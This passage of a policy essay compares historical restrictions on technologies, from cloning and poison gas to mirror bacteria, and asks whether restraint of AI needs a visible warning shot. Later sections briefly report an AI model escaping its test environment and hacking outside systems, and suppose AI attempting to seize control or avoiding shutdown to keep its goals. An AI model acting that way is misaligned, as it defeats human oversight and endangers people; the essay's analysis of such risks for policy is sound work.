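The tests did not establish how much of a boom people will tolerate, which the FAA had also been unable to determine in 1973, and officials still lack the data to say. Officials chose the limit of 0.11 psf because, in NASA's measurements and in a 1980 study of Concorde's secondary booms in New England, it separated flights whose booms had faded sufficiently from those whose booms had not. The new limit is therefore the level at which a boom has effectively disappeared, which is close to what the second exception of 1973 required.

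Engineers found a way to have some of the benefit of supersonic flight without the harm, and a rule that limited speed then prohibited more than its purpose required. By contrast, the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments suggested that the danger had been small all along. Nobody has shown that sonic booms are less annoying than people thought in 1964.

William Crossley, an aeronautics professor at Purdue University, has also revived the old doubt about overpressure. He told Aerospace America that a simple pressure level cannot show how annoying a flight will be, and suggested a limit based on how people hear sound. Victor Sparrow, who studies acoustics at Pennsylvania State University, thinks the proposed limit will probably protect the public until better data arrive, partly because it also covers secondary booms. Sparrow's view seems reasonable because the limit is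 low enough to allow little boom. Crossley's objection would matter much more if the FAA allowed louder booms.

Enforcement is a harder problem. Pilots still cannot hear what reaches the ground, so an airline would have to calculate a safe speed from the weather along the route and keep to it. NASA's software predicts booms well when atmospheric conditions are known. A test team can measure the air over a small area just before a flight, but an airline would have to rely on forecasts for a whole continent. The FAA acknowledges that doing this routinely is new. It also chose not to regulate focus booms, the louder booms an aircraft can make when it accelerates through Mach 1 or turns sharply, because they are brief and affect a small area.

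NASA is working on a different solution with its X-59, which first flew faster than sound in June 2026. The plane's shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people should hear a thump like a car door closing about 20 feet away. The FAA's proposal would not allow such a thump over land if it exceeded 0.11 psf. To set a higher limit, officials would have to know what people are willing to hear every day, and NASA plans to study how communities respond to X-59 flights.

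## The six cases compared

The ban on supersonic flight over land came early or late depending on which event one counts from, and most of the six cases have the same ambiguity. The table gives the first binding restriction in each case, whether imposed by a statute, a treaty or a condition on public money, and leaves out voluntary pauses. A plus sign means the demonstration came first.

| Technology | First binding restriction | Lag from earliest demonstration | Lag from full demonstration | Lag from first use |
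|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Victoria's infertility act, 1984 | Dolly, published February 1997: about −12 years | no cloned child yet: negative | none yet: negative |
| Heritable gene editing | Germany's Embryo Protection Act, December 1990 | edited human embryos, April 2015: about −24 years | edited children, announced November 2018: about −28 years | the same births: about −28 years |
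| Blinding lasers | Protocol IV, October 1995 | British dazzler, early 1980s: more than +10 years | American prototypes, 1991 at the latest: more than +4 years | none confirmed: negative |
| Recombinant DNA | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | joined molecules, published October 1972: almost +4 years | human insulin from bacteria, September 1978: about −2 years | insulin approved for patients, 1982: about −6 years |
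| Gain-of-function research | US funding pause, October 2014 | altered mousepox virus, 2001: about +13 years | ferret results, September 2011: +3 years | none known: negative |
| Supersonic flight over land | FAA ban, March 1973 | Yeager's flight, October 1947: over +25 years | airliner prototype passes Mach 1, June 1969: almost +4 years | Concorde service, January 1976: about −3 years |

The earliest demonstration is a precursor result in every row except the last, where it is a proof of principle. Four of the six restrictions came after the earliest demonstration, three came after the full demonstration, and none came after first use. Whether societies appear to have acted early or late therefore depends on which of these events the restriction is compared with.

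Human cloning and heritable gene editing are the only cases in which the order of restriction and demonstration stays the same throughout, and even that depends on what one counts. Biologists had raised tadpoles from the cells of adult frogs by 1975. If that was the precursor result for cloning, Victoria acted nine years after it rather than 12 years before. For gene editing, the order varies by country. Germany had a criminal law 28 years before the first edited children were born, while China passed one two years after. Japan relied on guidelines until July 2026, when its parliament passed a law against the birth of gene-edited children, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). That was almost eight years after He Jiankui's announcement.

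Choosing a different restriction usually changes the length of a lag but not whether the restriction came before or after the first demonstration. Counting from the American rules of February 2013 on funding and oversight shortens the gain-of-function lag from three years to about 17 months. Dating Protocol IV from 1998, when it took effect, lengthens its lags by almost three years.

The six histories contain about 30 restrictions, including voluntary pauses, later laws and international statements. Six came before any precursor result, about 20 came after one but before first use, and three came after first use. The six technologies were chosen to range from early restriction to late, and American policy on gain-of-function research accounts for many of the entries in the middle, so these proportions are not a measure of how often societies act early. All six of the earliest restrictions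 concern human reproduction. Parliaments in Victoria, Britain and Germany were writing laws on IVF and embryo research, which were already being practised, and added clauses on techniques that nobody had yet mastered.

### What might explain early restriction

Five conditions might make early restriction easier. The ratings below are rough and describe each technology at the time of its first binding restriction.

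| Technology | Value to those restrained | Moral revulsion | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Line to prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | low | strong | nobody | hard | fairly sharp |
| Heritable gene editing | low | strong | nobody | hard | fairly sharp |
| Blinding lasers | low | strong | a few armies | easy in use, hard in storage | narrow but workable |
| Recombinant DNA | high | weak | a growing number of laboratories | hard | graded by risk |
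| Gain-of-function research | disputed | mixed | perhaps a dozen laboratories | hard | vague |
| Supersonic flight over land | uncertain | none | two airliner programs | very easy | very sharp |

Ease of detection does not explain the timing. Nobody can hide a sonic boom, yet the FAA acted late. A clinic could edit an embryo in secret, yet Germany banned that before it was possible. Having a clear limit does not explain the timing either, since Mach 1 is the clearest limit in the table, while Victoria's legislators banned "cloning" without defining it. Both conditions matter more to what happens after a ban. The narrow wording on lasers helped governments agree within three weeks, and the vague wording on gain-of-function research has caused disputes for more than a decade.

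The number of capable actors is a nearly circular explanation for early restriction, because nobody has the capability before it is demonstrated. But it does help explain why early laws pass easily, since they take the capability away from no one. The contrast between lasers and landmines in 1995 suggests this.

The remaining conditions are low value and moral revulsion. Their effects are hard to separate because human cloning, heritable gene editing and blinding lasers combined both. A technology that was both highly valuable and widely abhorred would show which condition matters more, but none of the six was. Most governments ignored the Swedish and Swiss proposal of 1986, so revulsion alone was not enough to produce an early laser ban. Gain-of-function research had no product to sell, but its low commercial value alone did not lead to an early restriction.

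People also disagree about how valuable the technologies were. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the ban on reproductive cloning succeeded simply because hardly anyone wanted the technology. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists cloning and genetic modification of humans among technologies that probably have substantial economic value but have advanced slowly because of worries about safety or ethics. She argues that genetic modification could make whole countries more competitive, and that countries have barely pursued it even without an explicit agreement. Sandberg's account fits cloning better, since few parents have any use for a clone. Grace's is more plausible for gene editing, although no government is known to have wanted genetically modified citizens and decided against it.

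Sandberg also asks what makes bans last. He concludes that they can work if a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if a single authority decides on the ban and enforces it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties are involved. He adds that bans restrain research and commerce more than the technology itself, because scientists and companies usually work in the open and want to stay within the law. Some of the earliest bans covered heritable gene editing, but it needs only a small laboratory, and a single scientist was able to break China's rules. Of Sandberg's conditions, only low demand seems to help bans both come early and last.

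Six cases are too few to settle the question, because with five conditions one can make almost any account fit six technologies. Two of the cases are also not independent, since Germany's parliament banned cloning and heritable editing in the same act.

### Cases chosen because restraint happened

Another problem with the sample is that people cite these technologies because somebody restrained them, at least for a time. They have no reason to cite one that people feared, failed to restrict and then adopted. A list compiled this way can show that early restriction is possible, but not how common it is. Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of a United Nations University research center, said at an event described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) that regulators often give technologies serious attention only after markets have adopted them and come to depend on them. If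 he is right, the typical lag from first use is positive, but none of the six cases has a positive lag.

Sandberg's examples include attempts that failed. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it. The American government tried to limit the export of strong encryption in the 1990s, but people could easily copy the code and send it abroad. Governments have prosecuted file sharing and banned recreational drugs without eliminating either. In each case, people were already using the technology when the restriction came. This supports Heninger's view that preventing a technology is easier than removing it. However, demand may explain the failures instead, because a product already in use has customers, so late bans usually face more demand than early ones.

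Matthijs Maas has assembled a much larger collection, which he described as a preliminary longlist of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held back from it or abandoned it after developing it. Some decisions were unilateral, some were coordinated, and some were imposed by outsiders. He subjectively rated each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, and warned that many cases needed much more analysis.

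The causes on Maas's list vary widely. According to his Verfassungsblog essay, people in England did not adopt mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missiles. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust," a radiological weapon. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and that in a few cases people held back out of real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

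Many of these technologies may have been impractical. Nuclear-powered aircraft, which are on Maas's list, were dangerous and expensive. He attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought gasoline cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range. He accepts that governments dropped some projects because they thought them unworkable, too costly or redundant. His warning that people apply this explanation too freely is fair, but only the records of the people who made each decision could show which of the 160 cases were workable.

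Cases like the sawmills suggest that technological progress is less inevitable than people think, but an accidental delay is poor evidence that a society can restrain a technology on purpose. Grace's example of penicillin has the same limitation. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, and nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. Grace infers that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. But this delay happened without a ban, so a technology that stalls after a ban might have stalled anyway.

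### Three technologies that people did want

The research group AI Impacts tried to exclude worthless technologies by choosing only those from which somebody could have expected to gain. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching published work, then picked promising ones to study. Heninger completed three case studies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the dates and estimated value of each, and lists human genetic engineering among the plausible cases the group had not investigated.

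AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year from global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Nuclear power had spread through much of the world before many countries turned against it. American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power. In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one for COVID-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

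Of geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials, only geoengineering met with restraint before it was demonstrated, by the measure used for the six technologies, since nobody has yet shown that it works at full scale. Americans canceled a planned nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964, when other plants were already running. In 1974, Congress created the review boards that now restrict challenge trials, partly in response to earlier experiments on people. Restrictions on nuclear power and challenge trials therefore came after first use, unlike those on the six technologies.

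AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that strong social norms, especially when regulators enforce them, can hold back technologies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Scientists seem to have the most influence early on. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with that norm in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving harmful technologies but give them little credit for approving useful ones.

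AI Impacts' main doubt about its conclusion is whether anyone in a position to act was really tempted. Nuclear power reduces deaths from air pollution, but an electric company cannot charge people for the illness they avoid. Pfizer might not have earned more by finishing its vaccine two months sooner. The group could not tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Its estimate for geoengineering is also uncertain because, as the group points out, opponents say nobody has shown that it is safe, and this is partly because they oppose the experiments. These case studies show more convincingly than Maas's list that people give up things of value to society, but not that a company or government will give up something that would mainly benefit itself.

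### The gas declaration of 1899

On July 29, 1899, governments signed a declaration at The Hague in which they agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such shells in service. Germany and France accepted the ban, but the American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, refused, partly because nobody had yet shown that the shells would work. He also saw no moral difference between gassing soldiers and drowning sailors with a torpedo.

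On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas toward the French lines. The ban had come almost 16 years before this first large-scale use of lethal gas. Germany could argue that it had not violated the 1899 declaration, which covered projectiles and not cylinders. The delegates had prohibited the wrong method, as Britain's Parliament did with cloning in 1990. But better drafting would probably not have saved the ban, since by 1916 both sides were firing shells filled with lethal gas, which the declaration did prohibit.

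When governments banned poison gas in 1899, it had much in common with human cloning in the 1980s. Many people found the idea repugnant, nobody could yet do it, and nobody knew whether it would be worth doing. The ban was broken in the First World War, after trench warfare in France and Belgium gave generals who could not break through a reason to want gas. A pre-emptive ban is easy to sign because nobody yet knows what they are giving up, but governments may not keep it if the technology turns out to be valuable. The bans on human cloning and blinding lasers have never been tested in this way. One broken ban in a world war is limited evidence, but it suggests that whether an early ban lasts depends more on the technology's value than on revulsion. Governments banned gas warfare again in 1925, after seeing its effects.

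### Mirror bacteria, which nobody has built

Scientists who oppose creating mirror bacteria want a restriction well before a full demonstration. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make reversed versions of some proteins and strands of DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules and could reproduce.

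WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why that could be catastrophic. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria evolved to recognize natural bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, so both might fail to recognize a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics also depend on handedness, so only a few would work. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Even if scientists developed new drugs for people, they probably could not protect every other species at risk. The danger would arise only if someone built a mirror bacterium, because evolution cannot produce one from an ordinary bacterium without reversing all its molecules at once.

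According to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), scientists first warned against making mirror organisms in 1992. The campaign for restriction began in December 2024, when 38 scientists from nine countries published an analysis in *Science*. They argued that nobody should create these organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

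The WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), from the research organization RAND, puts it at ten to 30 years. But laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, according to a United Nations scientific advisory board quoted by Ireland. The appeal of 2024 therefore came after a precursor result but before a proof of principle, since nobody has made even a simple mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would be a major step toward a living mirror organism.

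Critics doubt both the size of the danger and the need to act now. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the threat, although he found the longer technical report more balanced. He told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the article included too little about how immune systems could respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and how many drugs might help. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers think it unwise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat. According to the essay *Mirror Life*, the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus sees the campaign as part of a longer history in which people imagined the worst about recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells.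 In his view, these technologies brought benefits without the disasters people had imagined.

Titus is right about recombinant DNA, but the comparison with mirror bacteria has a weakness. Biologists could test recombinant bacteria behind barriers that did not have to be perfect. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are correct, a single escape during testing could be irreversible. Perrin's objections are more useful because they are more specific, and scientists could investigate some of them with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

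Sources also disagree about how much societies would lose by banning mirror bacteria. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) lists more stable medicines and long-term data storage among the possible benefits. The WHO replies that chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without using bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm. If mirror bacteria offer little benefit, they resemble human cloning more than poison gas, and a successful ban would not show that societies can give up a technology they badly want.

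By late 2026, institutions had mostly issued advice about mirror life. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist, reports that Britain's main public research funder responded only by adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at a British think tank, told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warnings.

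The American funding ban of July 2026 is the exception, because scientists and universities that break it can lose federal money. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, has compared the problem to human genome editing, where he thinks guidelines from scientific bodies have largely held, according to Stanford FSI's *Health Policy Forum*. He doubts that mirror bacteria would end all life on Earth but considers the risk large enough to act on. If the full demonstration is ten to 30 years away, as forecast, the American ban will have preceded it by about that long, a lead comparable to that of Germany's ban on heritable gene editing.

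## Does restriction need a visible event?

The early cloning bans show that a society can restrict a technology before seeing it work. Many people who follow AI policy nevertheless expect governments to restrain AI only after a visible milestone, meaning a demonstration or incident that people outside the field notice and understand. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Restricting a technology imposes definite costs on organized groups, such as companies and their investors.
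2. Before a visible event, people dispute how dangerous the technology is.
3. Governments will not impose definite costs to avert a disputed danger until an event settles the dispute or seizes the public's attention.
4. Therefore, governments will restrain AI only after a visible milestone.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true of AI. But the argument depends on two claims that are stronger than they look: that every worthwhile restriction requires significant sacrifice, and that only a visible event can move a government to act.

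### Why governments wait

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are and still be able to change the technology, but that they often lack one or the other. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as saying that early on "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and that later "control has become costly and slow."

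Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time people could see it, cars had become difficult to change. According to Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Collingridge attributed this difficulty to interdependence, because changing one developed technology requires changing many others.

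The dilemma helps explain why governments wait, but it gives no reason to think waiting will work, since control may already be difficult by the time an event reveals the harm. Collingridge instead advised people to make decisions they could reverse quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that reversibility also costs money, and that someone who cannot foresee any harms cannot know how much to spend on it. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated how little people can foresee. In 1990, for example, people could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of a gasoline one.

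In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up an issue at one time and not another. He interviewed people in and around the American government who worked on health and transportation. He described three "streams" that run more or less separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have been developing, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when someone joins the three during a brief "policy window," which a disaster or a new administration can open. Kingdon found that crises mattered more in transportation than in health, and that they mostly reinforced existing concerns.

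Political scientists call sudden, rare and harmful events "focusing events." In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress passed an oil pollution law in August 1990, after what Birkland describes as a fourteen-year logjam. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. The radiation was invisible, unlike the oil that television could show on beaches, and people were already bitterly divided over nuclear power.

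Birkland also found that an event's effect depends largely on who is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed for research and safer building after earthquakes, but hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and Congress concentrated on relief. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he examined how some groups try to expand an issue after an event while others try to contain it. His evidence supports the premise that an event makes new rules more likely, especially if the harm is easy to see and somebody has organized in advance, but not the argument's stronger premise that governments never act without one.

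### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

American drug law is a standard example of a restriction that needed a disaster to pass. Under a 1938 act, manufacturers had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, and in 1961 he introduced a bill that would have required proof of effectiveness and weakened drug patents to bring down prices. Drug companies and the American Medical Association fought it, and by June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed much of its substance.

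Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Its manufacturer withdrew it there in November 1961, after doctors linked it to missing or shortened limbs in babies. The drug injured about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly refused to approve it. Even so, the company that hoped to sell it there had already given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients. On July 15, 1962, *The Washington Post* published Kelsey's story on its front page. Congress then revived Kefauver's bill and strengthened it, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after the article.

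Congress had not acted on the injuries alone. German doctors had raised the alarm eight months before the article, and in May the American pediatrician Helen Taussig, who had investigated the cases in Germany, described them to a House subcommittee. Congress acted once voters knew about the injuries in July, so the milestone, in the argument's terms, was the newspaper story more than the disaster.

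The new law was also only partly a response to the disaster. Congress tightened the rules on drug trials in direct response. But it also required proof of effectiveness, even though thalidomide was an effective sedative and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the 1938 safety rule. Congress added this requirement largely because Kefauver had a proposal ready, as Kingdon's account would predict. The disaster gave nobody a new reason to support Kefauver's patent provisions, and Congress left them out.

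Congress had likewise been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, but passed the 1938 act only after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people in the autumn of 1937. These two cases from drug regulation are good evidence that a disaster can end a legislative deadlock. But both involved an established industry defending products it already sold, so they are weaker evidence about technologies that nobody sells yet. Thalidomide's lag from first use was five years, whereas none of the six technologies had a positive lag.

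### Restrictions that cost nobody much

Germany's 1990 act is a poor counterexample to the claim that governments will not accept definite losses to avoid a disputed danger. The act took nothing away from any industry, so parliament never had to make that choice. The act does show that a government can sometimes avoid the choice by acting early.

Whether governments could do the same with AI depends on what they restrict. Nobody earns money from superintelligence yet. In his essay for AI Impacts, Heninger accepts that simple economic models predict a very large advantage for whoever adopts powerful AI. But he argues that policymakers don't know this to be true. They have only been told so, and promoters of other technologies have made similar promises. On this view, the economic benefits lost by giving up superintelligence are as speculative as the danger.

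That reasoning works better for a ban on a distant capability than for a limit on the research that leads to it. Companies hope to reach superintelligence by improving systems they already sell, and a limit on training those systems would immediately cost them and their investors money. The premise about costs probably holds for any AI restriction that would make much difference now.

### What can take the place of a disaster

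Expert judgment has sometimes been enough to prompt restriction without a visible event. The biologists who asked for a pause in 1974 could cite no accident, but their colleagues complied. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, discusses a disputed danger from particle colliders that experts also took seriously before any accident. A few physicists thought that new colliders at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and at CERN, near Geneva, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, while others thought this impossible. Specialists assessed the risk and concluded that the experiments could proceed.

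The article explains these responses by distinguishing how much scientists knew about the risks from how easily research could be controlled. They knew very little, but public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions. The researchers also worked in small networks where they could argue about the danger without much inflammatory rhetoric. The article also cites gain-of-function research, but the American funding pause of 2014 followed a summer of laboratory accidents, so it is less clear that expert judgment was enough in that case. The collider case has a different limitation, since the collider was allowed to run and nobody had to give anything up.

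AI research is harder to control in this way because private companies fund much of the most advanced work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists AI among technologies defined so loosely that rules may cover too much or too little. Experts warning about AI would have to overcome both problems.

Governments have occasionally restricted an established industry on the basis of a scientific theory. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. American regulators banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The ban is a counterexample to the claim that governments impose costs only after a visible event, but a limited one, because it covered one country and companies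 could cheaply fill spray cans with other gases. The Montreal Protocol, a more expensive international treaty that limited CFCs much more broadly, came in 1987, two years after the discovery of the hole, when people could already see the damage in a satellite picture.

Moral revulsion can also lead to restriction without a visible event, because people who think a technology is wrong in itself do not need proof that it is dangerous. Such revulsion was part of the case against human cloning. It would help restrain AI only if people came to object to creating superintelligence at all, not just to the risk of losing control of it.

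Finally, the event doesn't have to involve harm. Dolly was a healthy sheep, and her birth still led Clinton to restrict cloning within days of the scientific paper. Governments may need a visible event to react to, but if a precursor result counts as one, it could come years before the dangerous capability exists. That is much less alarming than needing a disaster first.

If the argument counts distant events, it can't be used to predict when governments will act, because almost any restriction will have such an event somewhere in its past. A defender would run into this problem by going further and attributing the cloning ban in Victoria's IVF law to the first IVF birth six years earlier.

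### Why an event may not be enough

COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong. The post argues that societies have still done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, even though stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater are well-understood measures. Countries agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, while the virus was still spreading. They adopted one in May 2025, after most people's attention had moved on. The United States did not take part, and the treaty gives no one power to enforce it.

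Nuclear accidents show how much politics affects the response to a visible event. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, countries adopted two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of accidents and one on helping each other respond. Fallout had crossed their borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff to draft treaties. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same severity rating but led only to a nonbinding international plan. Countries already had the conventions by then, which may explain part of the difference.

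An event may also lead governments to speed up a technology instead of restricting it. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, alarmed Americans tried to catch up. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Congress passed a major education bill within a year and that the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. The post cites this as evidence that institutions respond more readily to shocks than to forecasts. But the shock accelerated the technology, which makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who wants restraint. A frightening demonstration of AI by a rival country could have the same effect.

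People also interpret an event through what they already believe. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* argues that a disaster becomes a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean. A reader commenting on the piece objects that what one side regards as a warning shot, the other regards as an easily fixed bug. If a warning shot is defined as an event that convinces people, then saying that a warning shot will convince people is circular, so the definition has to describe the event independently of the reaction.

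### Will AI produce a warning shot that works?

A more useful definition of a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. There are reasons to expect such events from AI. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests a system might make a clumsy attempt to take control before it can succeed, especially if it expects its developers to change its goals. AI systems are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one might overestimate itself and fail in public.

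*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open whether such an event would lead to restraint, and asks for historical studies of what makes the response to a warning shot effective. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* is more pessimistic because of the conditions it says an event would have to meet. The event must be sudden, surprising and vivid, and come early enough to act on. People must attribute it to AI and respond with hostility to further AI development. Someone also needs to have a workable policy ready, as Kingdon argued.

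| Possible event | Why people would notice | Why it might not restrain AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that someone starts with AI's help | widespread illness and death | AI's role may be impossible to prove, and governments may want AI to help fight the disease |
| Armed robots used against a crowd | frightening footage | people may have grown used to drones, or may blame the police and the manufacturer |
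| Drones with far better AI-written software | lopsided battles | armies may want the same software |
| AI-aided attack on power, fuel or water | disruption of daily life | people may want AI for defense, or may blame a foreign enemy |

The comparison of past cyberattacks in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* somewhat supports the emphasis on vividness. A 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security profession. A less sophisticated attack in 2021 was more memorable because more people felt its effects. Criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers lined up for gasoline.

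The post favors an immediate halt to advancing AI, which is a motive for arguing against waiting. The doubts it raises are still plausible, but they apply mainly to a single event that changes everything at once, and the post allows that several smaller shocks and imperfect laws might accumulate. An event's size may not be the most important factor either. IAPP's *AI risks are here* describes a panel on regulatory shocks where one speaker said "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation" and pointed to timing and public pressure.

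Experts who doubt the danger may be especially hard to persuade. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The question most important to their disagreement was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. According to the post, this probably would not make researchers raise the alarm together. But the increase is tenfold, and a government might reasonably regulate an industry that had a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity. The skeptics were also predicting their own reactions, which people often do badly.

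### What incidents have done to public opinion

The most direct evidence comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. Engagious played arguments for AI safety rules to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions. In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

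For the second round, on August 13 and 20, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says many participants were horrified. Risks that had seemed far-fetched in July now seemed plausible.

This was not a controlled experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and also changed other passages between rounds, including one that now acknowledged how much the subject sounded like science fiction. The firm published no figures for the size of the effect. It still found that most participants had not heard of the incident before the researchers described it, so even a real and alarming event may not be visible. Participants in July already supported all six policies tested, including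 government testing and a mandatory "kill switch," whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the incident made the danger more believable to people who already wanted rules.

People can also change their minds after hearing arguments, without an incident. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes surveys of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20 percent lowered them. The attendees had chosen to come and were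 already unusually worried, and the surveys could not show whether the change lasted.

National polls suggest that public support for restricting AI came before the incidents of summer 2026. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 American adults in July and August 2025, in which about 67 percent favored a temporary pause and 16 percent opposed it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, also found broad agreement that AI needs regulation. People who thought AI highly risky were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference. An incident that raises the perceived risk might therefore raise support, but this correlation cannot establish that it would.

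In May 2026, before the incidents became known, more than 70 percent of Americans in a YouGov poll thought AI was advancing too quickly (Axios, *An AI hate wave is here*, 2026). In October, after the incidents, the figure was 64 percent in a poll by a different pollster (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The polls are not comparable enough to show that concern fell, but they give no sign that it jumped. About 8 in 10 people in the October poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

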